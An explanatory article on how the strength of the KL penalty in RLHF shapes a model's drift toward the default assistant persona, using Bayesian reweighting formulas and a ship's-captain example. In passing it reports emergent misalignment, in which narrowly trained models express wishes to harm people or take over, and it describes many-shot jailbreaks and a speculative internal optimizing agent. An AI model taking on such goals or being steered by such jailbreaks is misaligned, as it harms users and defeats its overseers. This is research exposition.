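# KL penalty strength in RLHF and the pull toward the default assistant persona

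## What are the KL penalty and the default assistant persona?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. Most versions reward the model for replies that people prefer and apply a penalty, called the KL penalty, when it moves away from an earlier copy of itself. The name comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Models that have gone through RLHF and its companion stages tend to answer as a polite and helpful AI assistant, known as the default assistant persona, although the text they first learned from contains many other voices. The penalty and the persona are plausibly linked, because a weaker penalty lets training move the model further toward whatever the reward favours, and the people who supply the judgements are usually rating an assistant's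 replies.

### From base model to assistant

A language model starts as a base model, which its developers train only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Such a model continues whatever text it receives. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the largest Llama 3.1 base model received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with scraps of web pages about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and other topics. Tülu 3 405B, a fully post-trained model, named George W. Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

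Post-training means all the training that comes after the base model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each of over 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. In the last step, the SFT model wrote replies to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the SFT model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

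Ouyang and colleagues fitted the reward model so that the difference between two replies' scores is the log odds that a contractor prefers one to the other. Equal scores mean that the contractor is equally likely to prefer either reply, and a gap of 1 means that the contractor prefers the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time.

Post-training has since become more complex. Lambert divides it into SFT, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Preference training includes RLHF and related methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the model to preference pairs without a separate reward model. Some developers now train a set of specialist models and distil them into one; Kimi K3 was distilled from nine. Nobody can therefore attribute a finished commercial model's character to its KL penalty alone,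 and isolating the penalty's effect requires experiments in which only the penalty changes.

### The objective

A reward model only approximates the judgments of the people whose rankings it learned from, so training hard against it can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language and excessive special characters. Ouyang and colleagues' stated reason for adding the KL penalty was to limit this kind of over-optimization, not to keep a range of characters available.

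With the penalty in place, training looks for the model π that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply to it from the trained model π, r is the reward model's score, and E is the average over the training prompts and π's replies. The reference model π₀ is a frozen earlier model, usually the SFT model. The KL term is the KL distance between π and π₀, also averaged over the training prompts, and β is the penalty weight. The smaller β is, the further the trained model can move from the reference model for the same gain in reward. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used this kind of penalty in 2026.

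For two distributions P and Q over the same set of replies, the divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

To calculate the KL divergence, one divides each reply's probability under P by its probability under Q, takes the logarithm, and averages the results over replies sampled from P. The divergence is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Summing over every possible reply is infeasible, so implementations sample replies from the model in training, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and subtract.

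A small case shows the sizes involved. Suppose that every reply is either in the assistant's voice or in some other voice, that half of the reference model's replies are in the assistant's voice, and that after training the share is 99%. The divergence over that choice is 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64 nats. Removing the last 1% of other voices brings it to ln 2, or 0.69. The other voices can thus vanish completely for a modest and finite charge. Swapping the two distributions gives 1.61 nats instead of 0.64, which is one reason why the divergence is not a distance in the mathematician's sense, although the field commonly calls it one. In the direction that RLHF uses, the penalty is severe when the trained model often produces what the reference model almost never would, and mild when it stops producing something that the reference model produced fairly often. (Over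 complete replies the figure is at least 0.64 nats and normally much more, because every change of wording within a voice counts too.)

Two features of the objective affect how well the KL penalty protects the model's ability to play other characters. First, the KL distance is averaged only over the training prompts, so if few of them ask the model to play a part, changes in that ability barely affect the penalty. Second, the reference model is the SFT model, which has already learned to imitate an assistant's answers. An enormous β would therefore keep the trained model almost identical to the SFT model rather than restore the base model's wider range of characters.

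### Why β needs a scale

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. In the example above, the move from 50% to 99% incurs a penalty of 0.064 when β = 0.1. If replies in the assistant's voice score 1 point higher on average than the others, the move raises the expected reward by 0.49, far more than the penalty. If they score only 0.1 higher, the gain is 0.049, which is less than the penalty. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so two papers that both report β = 0.1 may describe models trained under penalties of very different effective strength. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the best policy, which let Ouyang and colleagues set the average score of the contractors' own answers to zero.

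The notation can also be confusing because papers define β differently. Usually β multiplies the divergence, so a small β means a weak penalty. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) multiplies the divergence by 1/β instead, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. A β of 10 in that paper corresponds to 0.1 in the usual notation.

### Personas, defaults and attractors

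A persona is a character with a stable voice, traits and views that a model enacts in its replies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why a base model should have many personas. In their example, a story has Linda ask her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda does not know. It has to represent people in the same way to continue speeches, forum arguments and other human writing.

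On their account, the assistant is one more character of this kind. Even a base model can play it when the prompt looks like a transcript of a helpful assistant, and one early set-up used a prompt of fourteen sample conversations. Post-training then refines the character. On a related reading of the RLHF objective, training is a Bayesian update of the probabilities the model assigns to different characters. Marks and colleagues distinguish the assistant from the network that generates its lines, and say they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this account explains.

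The default assistant persona is the character that a post-trained model enacts when nothing in the prompt asks for another. Developers shape it deliberately, and Lambert describes "character training" as the part of post-training that gives a model a stable persona of its own. Some pull toward the default persona is therefore intended, and it becomes a fault only when it persists after a user has asked for a different one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in models' internal activity that represents the assistant, and concluded that post-training ties models to this persona only loosely. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own workings, could move a model away from the assistant and into other characters, which they call persona drift.

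People often call the assistant persona an attractor, which is a stronger claim than calling it a default. An attractor is a state that conversations move toward from many starting points and return to after a disturbance. A model that opens every conversation as the assistant has a strong default, but that does not show that a conversation that starts in another character will end with the assistant.

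Attractors can also be very different from the default assistant persona. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a 2026 post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes long exchanges between models. Some moved from talk about AI experience to increasingly grand metaphors, then to farewells that filled 30 to 50% of the turns, and finally to bare punctuation. The post also covers runs on training checkpoints of Olmo, an open model, some of which were stuck alternating between two empty pleasantries by the eleventh turn. The pleasantries sound like an assistant, but the metaphors and bare punctuation are not how an assistant normally writes.

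### Default collapse, steerability loss and reversion

When people complain that a model "always goes back to being the assistant," they can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often cited as evidence for the others.

Default collapse occurs when a model's replies to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective or character. Steerability is how faithfully the model enacts a perspective or character when told to, and steerability loss is a decline in it. Dierking and colleagues distinguish the two problems and test them separately. They ask the model a question without indicating a viewpoint, then ask it again with a description of a viewpoint and an instruction to answer accordingly. A model can have either problem without the other. In their example, an assistant may suggest recipes with animal products by default, which is harmless as long as it switches when it learns that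 the user is vegan. Their experiments concern opposed cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Applying the results to characters with a voice and a biography requires assuming that they carry over, which is a reasonable starting assumption.

Reversion is the return from an assigned persona to the default one during use. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned fictional characters such as HAL 9000 to seven models and kept each dialogue going for more than 100 rounds. They also ran the same models with no character assigned, and report that each model's replies in character came to resemble its replies without one. This comparison is needed to identify reversion, because a character can also become vague without the model returning to its default persona.

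There may be causes other than time. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines a case where standing instructions at the system level no longer anchored a persona, but the conversation still contained plenty of material about it. The model could still represent the persona without speaking as it in the first person.

To distinguish the three, suppose a user tells a model to play a gruff ship's captain and asks how to moor a boat overnight.

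A model can have default collapse and no other fault. For example, it might answer the question in the same courteous assistant's voice in all of a thousand samples when the prompt doesn't mention a captain. When the prompt tells it to be the captain, it answers gruffly, "Double your lines, and don't come crying to me about the tide", and it still speaks that way at the hundredth turn.

Another might answer the bare question in all sorts of voices, now a harbour official, now a weekend sailor, now an assistant. Told to be the captain, it produces a tidy paragraph of advice with "Ahoy!" in front, and the imitation is exactly as thin a hundred turns later. That model has lost steerability without having a collapsed default, and it has not reverted, since the captain never properly arrived. (Severe steerability loss can hide reversion for this reason: a persona that fails at the first turn has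 nowhere to fall back from.)

A third model might answer six in ten bare questions like an assistant and the rest in other voices, and play the captain perfectly when told to. By the sixtieth turn, however, it has dropped the captain's growl and returned to the same six-in-ten mixture. This is only reversion, because the default was never narrow and the model followed the instruction at first.

Neither the reward nor the KL distance shows which of these models a training run has produced, so each property needs its own test. An experimenter can adjust two settings, β and the length of training. Dierking and colleagues count both a weaker penalty and more training steps as greater "post-training pressure", or optimization pressure. The cleanest experiment would start several runs from the same model, with the same reward and prompts, and vary only β or only the number of steps. It would then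 test each resulting model with neutral questions, with explicit instructions and over a long conversation. These tests would show whether a smaller β or longer training narrows the default, weakens the model's response to an instruction to be someone else, or makes it return to the assistant persona sooner after it has complied.

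## How does reward training change the odds between characters?

For any reward and any penalty weight β above zero, the RLHF objective has exactly one best distribution over replies. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that this is the reference model's distribution with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Training therefore resembles a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the reference model is a mixture of characters, the same multiplication changes the odds between them, and β controls by how much.

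### The optimum is a reweighted reference model

For a single prompt x, the objective with its KL term written out is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Both averages run over replies from π. Since r equals β · ln( exp(r/β) ), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β · E[ ln( π(y|x) / ( π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

The product π₀ · exp(r/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that its values over all replies do not sum to one. Call their sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the target:

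π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z

Written in terms of the target, the objective is β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π, so training can only change the divergence from the target. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the target is the unique optimum. (This divergence is separate from the KL penalty.)

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and the target is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A smaller β raises the probability to a higher power. At β = 0.1 the power is ten, which has the same effect as counting one piece of evidence ten times.

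Filtering replies from the reference model would produce exactly π* without any training. Shifting all the rewards so that the highest is zero leaves π* unchanged, because Z absorbs constants. The filter then draws a reply from the reference model, keeps it with probability exp(r/β), where r is the shifted reward, and otherwise discards it and draws again. When β is very large, the filter keeps nearly every reply, so π* is close to the reference model. As β approaches zero, π* concentrates on the highest-scoring replies. At any β, two replies with equal rewards keep the odds they had relative to each other in the reference model, and a reply that the reference model would never produce has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward.

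### From replies to characters

The theorem is about replies. Applying it to characters requires a further assumption, that the reference model's distribution is a mixture in which each character c has a weight w and its own way of answering, p:

π₀(y|x) = Σ w_c(x) · p_c(y|x)

The weight w_c(x) is the probability that the reference model answers prompt x as character c. Substituting the mixture into the formula for π* and collecting the terms that belong to each character gives

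new weight of c = w_c(x) · m_c(x) / Z

where m_c(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over that character's replies to the prompt. Each character's old weight is multiplied by this average, and Z, which is now the sum of w_c · m_c over all the characters, rescales the results.

The algebra is exact, but treating the distribution over replies as a mixture of characters is an interpretation added to the theorem. The same distribution can be divided in many other ways, for example into long and short replies or into cautious and blunt ones, and the objective gives no reason to prefer the division into characters.

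The same substitution applies within each character. A reply's probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, so replies that score well become more common. Training can therefore change how a character talks as well as make it rarer.

When reward depends only on which character is replying, training changes the log odds between two characters by the gap between their rewards divided by β. In the earlier case, where half of the reference model's replies are in the assistant's voice, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.1 makes the odds e to 1, so the assistant's share rises from 50% to 73% and stops there. With a gap of 1 at the same β, it would rise to 99.995%.

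### A worked example

Suppose a prompt tells the model to be a gruff ship's captain, and the reference model answers as the captain 99% of the time and as the assistant 1% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model gives every assistant reply 1.0 and every captain reply 0.6.

Of 10,000 replies from the reference model, 9,900 are the captain's and 100 are the assistant's. At β = 0.1, the filter keeps all 100 of the assistant's replies. It keeps each of the captain's with probability exp(−0.4/0.1), or 1.8%, so about 181 of the captain's remain. The captain's share of the surviving replies is 181 out of 281, or 64%.

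| β | Captain's share when the assistant's replies earn 0.4 more | Captain's share when the captain's replies earn 0.4 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93% | 99.86% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 99.98% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 99.9997% |

In the middle column, the captain's probability drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as β falls by a factor of four, with the prompt and rewards unchanged. The two characters are equally likely when β is about 0.087.

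Starting odds of 99 to 1 in the captain's favour can outweigh a reward deficit of up to β · ln 99, which is 0.92 points at β = 0.2, 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.23 at β = 0.05. The captain's deficit is 0.4, so he remains the likelier speaker at β = 0.2 and 0.1 but not at 0.05. The most direct argument that a weak penalty strengthens the pull toward the assistant is that a smaller β reduces the reward deficit an instruction in the prompt can outweigh. A more explicit prompt can make up for some of the loss. If it raised the starting odds to 999 to 1, the captain's share at β = 0.1 would be 95% instead of 64%.

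The right-hand column reverses the rewards, so staying in character now earns the higher reward. A weaker penalty then makes the persona more likely, and at β = 0.05 the assistant appears about once in 295,000 replies. The size of β determines how much a difference in reward changes the odds, and the reward model determines which character benefits. If the raters saw many persona prompts and preferred replies that played the part, the right-hand column is the better guide. If they mostly rated answers to ordinary requests, the reward model may have learned to score courteous, orderly replies higher, and may give the captain lower scores for his manners.

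In practice, a character's replies earn different rewards, and the spread affects the character's share. Suppose a fifth of the captain's replies earn 1.2 and the rest earn 0.45. His average is still 0.6, well below the assistant's 1.0, yet his share is now 98.3% at β = 0.2, 99.3% at β = 0.1 and 99.9% at β = 0.05. The exponential gives so much weight to his best replies that his average hardly matters.

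This may be only a partial success. If the replies that earn a reward of 1.2 are the ones where the captain is polite and organized, they make up 99.8% of what he says after training at β = 0.1. A researcher who counted how often the model answered as the captain would find almost no drop, but a user who wanted a gruff captain would get an assistant that uses nautical words.

### The persona selection model

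Marks and colleagues reach a similar view with their persona selection model, which treats the base model's many personas as a probability distribution. This distribution includes competing hypotheses about the speaker labelled "Assistant" in a dialogue, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each prompt and reply used in post-training serves as evidence, adding weight to hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that reply and reducing the weight of the others.

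Reward training still leaves a distribution over characters, so the Assistant can vary between contexts, and the text the model is given during use updates that distribution further. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. These prompts contain many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests, which they argue are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything. A persona prompt would work the same way, by providing evidence about the speaker that competes with the evidence from training.

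In the mixture calculation, a character gains weight when its replies score well, but in the persona selection model, it gains weight when it is the kind of character that would have given the trained reply. The persona selection model also has no term for the penalty weight β, so it does not by itself predict the effect of a smaller β. Unlike the theorem, it gives a reason why training a language model on one kind of prompt would affect its behaviour on another.

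Much of the support for the persona selection model comes from experiments with narrow training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming tasks, and it then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. They trained another model to use archaic names for birds, and it answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming that the United States had 38 states. Under the persona selection model, these results make sense because a person who shows the trained behaviour is more likely to show the other behaviour too. Inoculation prompting fits the same explanation. When the training prompts include an explicit request for insecure code, the broad misbehaviour does not appear, because writing it on request is not a sign of malice.

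A sceptic could object that the explanation would fit either result. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers rather than malicious ones, so if the model had stayed well-behaved, one could have cited that as support too. The Bayesian answer is that the prior already includes this base rate. The odds shift towards a malicious character if malicious authors write such code at a higher rate than other authors do, which is likely here because the vulnerabilities in the training data appear unprompted. This explains the direction of the effect, but predicting its size would require estimating the likelihoods before seeing the result, and Marks and colleagues do not offer such estimates. They also do not claim that a model always stays in character. For example, a model that has to repeat one word many times can lapse into text that resembles its original training data, in no particular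 voice.

### Does training reach the optimum?

The formula for π* describes the best possible distribution, and a trained network may be some way from it. Korbak and colleagues treat choosing a target distribution and approximating it as separate problems, and note that the network may be unable to represent the target. Their Bayesian account also does not yet explain a finding by Bai and colleagues (2022) that average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance throughout RLHF.

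Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, says that RLHF amounts to conditioning the reference model on the reward only "in the limit". Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, discuss the stronger claim that the models RLHF produces in practice are best understood as conditioned versions of the original. They call this claim the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain.

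They are unsure what else training might build. A base model needs internal machinery for predicting people who pursue goals. Reinforcement learning might at first make the model predict a very helpful agent, then strip away everything except that agent's core optimization process, until the network uses the machinery to choose its own actions. Training might also favour such an agent if implementing one directly is simpler than describing the right helpful character.

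The outcome would help show whether a better prompt could bring the captain back. If the conditioning hypothesis is true, training has only lowered the odds of other characters, and strong enough evidence in the prompt can raise those odds again. If training has removed part of the model's ability to play them, the odds formula no longer describes the model and a better prompt may not help.

Even if the hypothesis is roughly right, the trained model is likely to err toward dropping minor characters. Training minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), which, like the KL penalty, rises only slightly when the model leaves out something unlikely. Suppose that on a neutral prompt the target π* gives the assistant 90% and all the other voices together 10%. A model that dropped the other voices completely would fall short of the optimum by β · ln(1/0.9), about 0.01 reward points at β = 0.1. A network that cannot match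 the target exactly can therefore lose its minor characters with almost no effect on the training objective. Some methods, such as generative distributional control, minimize the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π* ‖ π), which is infinite if the model drops a voice altogether. Korbak and colleagues describe that method's results as comparable with those of KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

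### Prompts outside the training set

The captain example assumed that training included the captain prompt. The theorem applies to each prompt separately, and a flexible enough network would reach the best distribution for each training prompt independently. A prompt that never occurs in training does not affect the objective, so any behaviour on that prompt is compatible with the optimum. If RLHF on ordinary requests weakens personas that users assign later, the cause must be generalization, which is possible because the same weights produce the replies to every prompt.

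The persona selection model gives a reason to expect that rewarding answers to plain questions will have some effect on replies to persona prompts, since a hypothesis about who the speaker is applies wherever that speaker appears. Inoculation prompting suggests a limit, because a reply that the prompt asked for reveals little about the speaker's character. Thousands of courteous answers to plain questions would then be strong evidence that the default speaker is a courteous assistant, but only weak evidence about how the speaker responds when told to be a captain. Rewarding assistant-like answers to persona prompts would be far more damaging, since those answers are evidence of a speaker who ignores such instructions. This is an inference from the persona selection model, and the experiments behind it did not compare runs that differed only in β. Tests with steering prompts are needed to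 show how far the effect spreads in practice.

Evidence from finished models is mixed on whether post-training on dialogues changes behaviour outside them. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue formatting, the model continued the text as if it were metadata in a programming notebook, much as a base model might. Post-training had evidently left a good deal of its behaviour outside dialogues unchanged. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a list of instructions for making anthrax, also without dialogue formatting, it changed the subject every time. Persona prompts normally arrive inside a dialogue, which makes them much closer to the training prompts than a bare line of text is, so base-like behaviour outside dialogues is only modestly reassuring.

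### The penalty anchors to an assistant

The reference model is usually the SFT model, so the prior in the formula favors the assistant over other characters, and a strong KL penalty keeps the odds close to that prior.

Suppose that the base model would have played the captain 99% of the time, and that SFT has reduced this to 70%. A very large β would now keep the captain at 70%. If the reward favours the assistant by 0.4, as before, the captain's share at β = 0.1 falls to 4%, compared with 64% when he started at 99%. If the reward favours the captain by 0.4, the same β raises his share from 70% to 99%, and a stronger penalty would reduce this gain. Increasing β to correct this model's neglect of its personas would therefore help preserve the neglect that SFT introduced.

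Korbak compares the stages of post-training to the layers of a wedding cake, with the posterior from each stage serving as the prior for the next. If a second round of RLHF uses the result of the first as its reference model, the exponents add, so two rounds at β = 0.2 with the same reward have the same target as a single round at β = 0.1. The captain's share would fall from 99% to 93% after the first round and to 64% after the second.

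Korbak also argues that keeping a model close to human text is a useful safety constraint. Developers can never be certain that they have the right reward function, and internet text carries a lot of implicit information about what people prefer. Staying close to that text may also keep the model's behaviour understandable to people. This is a good argument for a penalty that measures distance from the base model, but a weaker one for the usual penalty.

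### Can characters be separated?

The mixture treats each character as a separate component that training can make more or less common. But in a network, the characters share weights, so changing one may change the others.

Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a human offers one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads leads to a question about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails leads to a script to help poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, including ones with heads and tails swapped, it systematically favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while the base model it came from usually stayed close to even. The assistant's preferences had therefore influenced the model's prediction of the human's words.

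One explanation they consider is persona leakage, in which post-training strengthens the assistant's traits in everything the model writes, perhaps across all its personas. If so, the mixture calculation leaves out part of the damage. The captain could still answer 99% of the time while becoming steadily more accommodating, even if none of his replies had ever received a reward. They also describe a possibility closer to the mixture, in which post-training builds a mechanism that selects between personas and leaves the personas largely unchanged.

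A change in which character the model selects and a change in the captain himself can look identical in a single reply, because both produce a captain who sounds like an assistant. If only the selection has changed, adding several pages of the captain's earlier dialogue to the prompt should fully restore his gruff voice. If the captain himself has changed, the improvement should level off before he matches the captain the base model could play.

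## Is training longer the same as weakening the penalty?

A smaller penalty weight β and a longer run both move a model further from the reference model, but β determines the target distribution, while the number of steps determines how far the model gets along the path to it. Under one idealized update rule, an unpenalized run that stops early produces exactly the same model as a penalized run that reaches its target. Actual training departs from this rule, in some ways that hurt the less common characters.

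### How β sets the target

At the optimum, the log odds between two characters shift by their reward gap divided by β, so even a small gap can have a large effect when β is small. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 at β = 0.1, by 148 at β = 0.02 and by 22,000 at β = 0.01. The table applies these factors to the earlier ship's captain prompt. The starting odds are still 99 to 1 for the captain, but every assistant reply now earns only 0.1 more than every captain reply. The last column is for a penalty that reverses the divergence, which is discussed below.

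| β | Factor on the assistant's odds, usual penalty | Assistant's share, usual penalty | Assistant's share, reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.001 | more than 10⁴³ | almost exactly 100% | 99% |

On the reward scale that Ouyang and colleagues used, a gap of 0.1 means that contractors prefer the higher-scoring reply only 52.5% of the time. When they tried different penalty weights for InstructGPT, 0 and 2 did badly, and 0.01 to 0.02 did best. At those best weights, even such a slight preference for the assistant's reply would make the optimal policy answer mostly as the assistant, on a prompt where the reference model almost always played the captain. A weight that suits ordinary requests may therefore be a poor choice for keeping characters available.

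GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the loss of variety is often a property of the target distribution itself. If that distribution has one dominant kind of reply, better optimization or more exploration will not bring the others back. They call a target multimodal when all high-reward replies have high probability, and they show that two common situations rule this out, one of which is a small β with unequal rewards, as in the table.

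The other case is equal rewards with unequal starting odds, which is normal when a program checks the answers and gives 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. Equal rewards leave the starting odds unchanged at every β, so if the reward ignores the speaker's voice, a weaker penalty makes a rare character neither rarer nor more common relative to the others.

Two kinds of reply with different rewards can both remain common only near the β at which they are equally likely. This tie occurs where β equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the starting odds. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the two best regions had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference model, so the tie should be at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. The trained policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts. In the captain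 example, the tie is at β = 0.022, and each character keeps at least a tenth of the replies only when β is between about 0.015 and 0.042. Other prompts have different reward gaps and starting odds, so a single β cannot keep the characters balanced on all of them.

Disagreement between raters makes this worse. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the assistant's reply and 40% prefer the captain's. An accurate reward model gives the assistant a lead of ln(60/40), or 0.41 points. If the reference model was equally likely to use either voice, training at β = 1 would reproduce the raters' split exactly. At β = 0.1 the assistant would get 98% of the replies, and at β = 0.02 the captain would appear less than once in 100 million. Researchers call this preference collapse, because a minority preference practically disappears from the model's behaviour even though the reward model recorded it correctly. Setting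 β to 1 doesn't always solve the problem. If the reference model already favoured the assistant by 99 to 1, the trained model would use the assistant's voice in 99.3% of replies.

### Reversing the divergence

An obvious way to reduce the loss of voices is to swap the two distributions in the penalty. The reversed divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), penalizes π far more heavily for losing voices that π₀ has, so textbooks call it mode-covering and the usual direction mode-seeking.

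According to GX-Chen and colleagues, this intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, such as a single bell curve to a curve with two peaks. A distribution flexible enough to match both peaks will do so under either direction. In reward training, the main effect of swapping the penalty is to change the target, which becomes

π(y|x) = β · π₀(y|x) / ( Λ − r(x, y) )

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is small, Λ is very close to the highest reward. The best replies then have a tiny denominator and take most of the probability.

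*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that under the reversed penalty, the total share of all strategies except the best is at most β times their original share, divided by the reward gap. In the captain example at β = 0.001, this bound is 0.001 · 0.99/0.1, or just under 1%. At small values of β, the captain's share falls roughly in proportion to β, instead of exponentially as it does under the usual penalty. This helps at β = 0.01, where he keeps 10% of the replies instead of 0.4%, but at β = 0.02 the reversed penalty leaves him with 20%, half as much as the usual one. Reversing the penalty changes where and how sharply the collapse happens, but a small enough β still causes it.

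Developers who train models to reason may also have little use for the extra variety. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions of the KL penalty when training a small Qwen model on mathematics. The usual direction gave better results, probably because the other kept the model's outputs more random than was useful. In role-play, that extra randomness could still include the alternative voices a user wants.

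### When the network cannot reach the target

With right-or-wrong rewards, the ideal target preserves minority characters surprisingly well. As β approaches zero, it becomes the reference model with all the wrong replies filtered out. If the assistant solves 80% of a set of problems and the captain solves 70%, the filter keeps those shares of their replies, so the odds shift in the assistant's favour by a factor of at most 80/70, or about 1.14, however small β is. A fixed reward gap of 0.1 between the two characters would shift the odds far more when β is small. The average gap is the same in both cases, but with right-or-wrong rewards many of the captain's replies earn the top reward.

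*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains why models may still collapse. Without a penalty, every distribution that produces only correct replies gets the same score, including one that repeats a single correct reply forever. Adding a penalty with a small β gives the filtered reference model the highest score, but this helps only if the network can represent that model or something close to it. Otherwise, the most accurate distributions it can represent tend to be narrow, because memorizing one correct reply is much easier than spreading probability over all of them in the right proportions. A small β gives accuracy so much weight that training favours these narrow distributions despite the loss of variety.

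Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, which is true of 9 of the 27. The trained model sees only the previous symbol, so it cannot use the first one when it chooses the last. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying. It gives little probability to the other six correct sequences, which make up about 49% of the filtered reference model. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. The same model comes much closer to the filtered distribution when Dymetman fits it with a different measure of distance, so its limited memory does not force it to collapse this far.

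This also explains why the direction of a divergence can matter in practice even though GX-Chen and colleagues are right about the target. They compare optima that a flexible model can reach. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions during long reasoning runs and found that training under standard penalties discarded useful ways of reasoning, which made the reversed divergence much higher. If one steady voice is similarly easier for a network to produce than the right mixture of voices, a small β would favour the steady voice more than the rewards justify. This extension is a conjecture, since Dymetman's example doesn't involve characters.

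### Changing character costs few nats

The KL penalty protects a model's character only weakly, because even a complete change of character produces a small KL distance. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt as some character with probability p, and training makes the model answer as that character every time, without changing how the character talks. The reference model's probability of giving any of the character's replies is then at least p times the new model's. The log ratio of the new model's probability to the reference model's is therefore at most ln(1/p), and so is its average, the KL distance. This limit is about 4.6 nats for a character that the reference model plays one time in a hundred, and about 6.9 nats for one it plays one time in a thousand.

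The length of the reply does not affect this limit. Most of the penalty comes from the opening words, where the new model starts using a voice that is unlikely under the reference model. After those words, the reference model would probably continue in the same voice, so the two models' predictions are similar and the rest of the reply adds little to the penalty. In contrast, a change that affects every word and adds 0.05 nats per token (a word or part of a word) adds 10 nats over a reply of 200 tokens. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing repeated text or strange characters throughout a reply than at preventing a switch from one fluent voice to another.

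In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculated the KL distance of best-of-n, which samples n replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. The distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 replies and 10 nats for the best of 60,000. They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n to get a similar amount of optimization. A distance of 4.6 nats is therefore small compared with those in their experiments. Gao and colleagues also warn that a very small but well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL distance, and a switch of character is a good example.

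At β = 0.02, a model that switches entirely to a character the reference model plays one time in a hundred incurs a KL penalty of 0.09 points of reward. A preference of 52.3% to 47.7% among the raters would be enough to offset it. An equally small reward for obeying instructions could bring back a captain who is just as rare in the reference model.

### How the number of steps sets the path

Under an idealized update rule, each unit of unpenalized training multiplies every reply's probability by exp(reward) and rescales. After t units, each original probability has been multiplied by exp(t · reward) and rescaled, which is exactly the optimum for a penalty weight of β = 1/t. Stopping at t = 10 therefore gives the same model as training to the optimum with β = 0.1.

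If the run does have a penalty, the penalty pulls the log odds back in proportion to how far they have moved. The shift after t units is

(reward gap / β) · (1 − exp(−βt))

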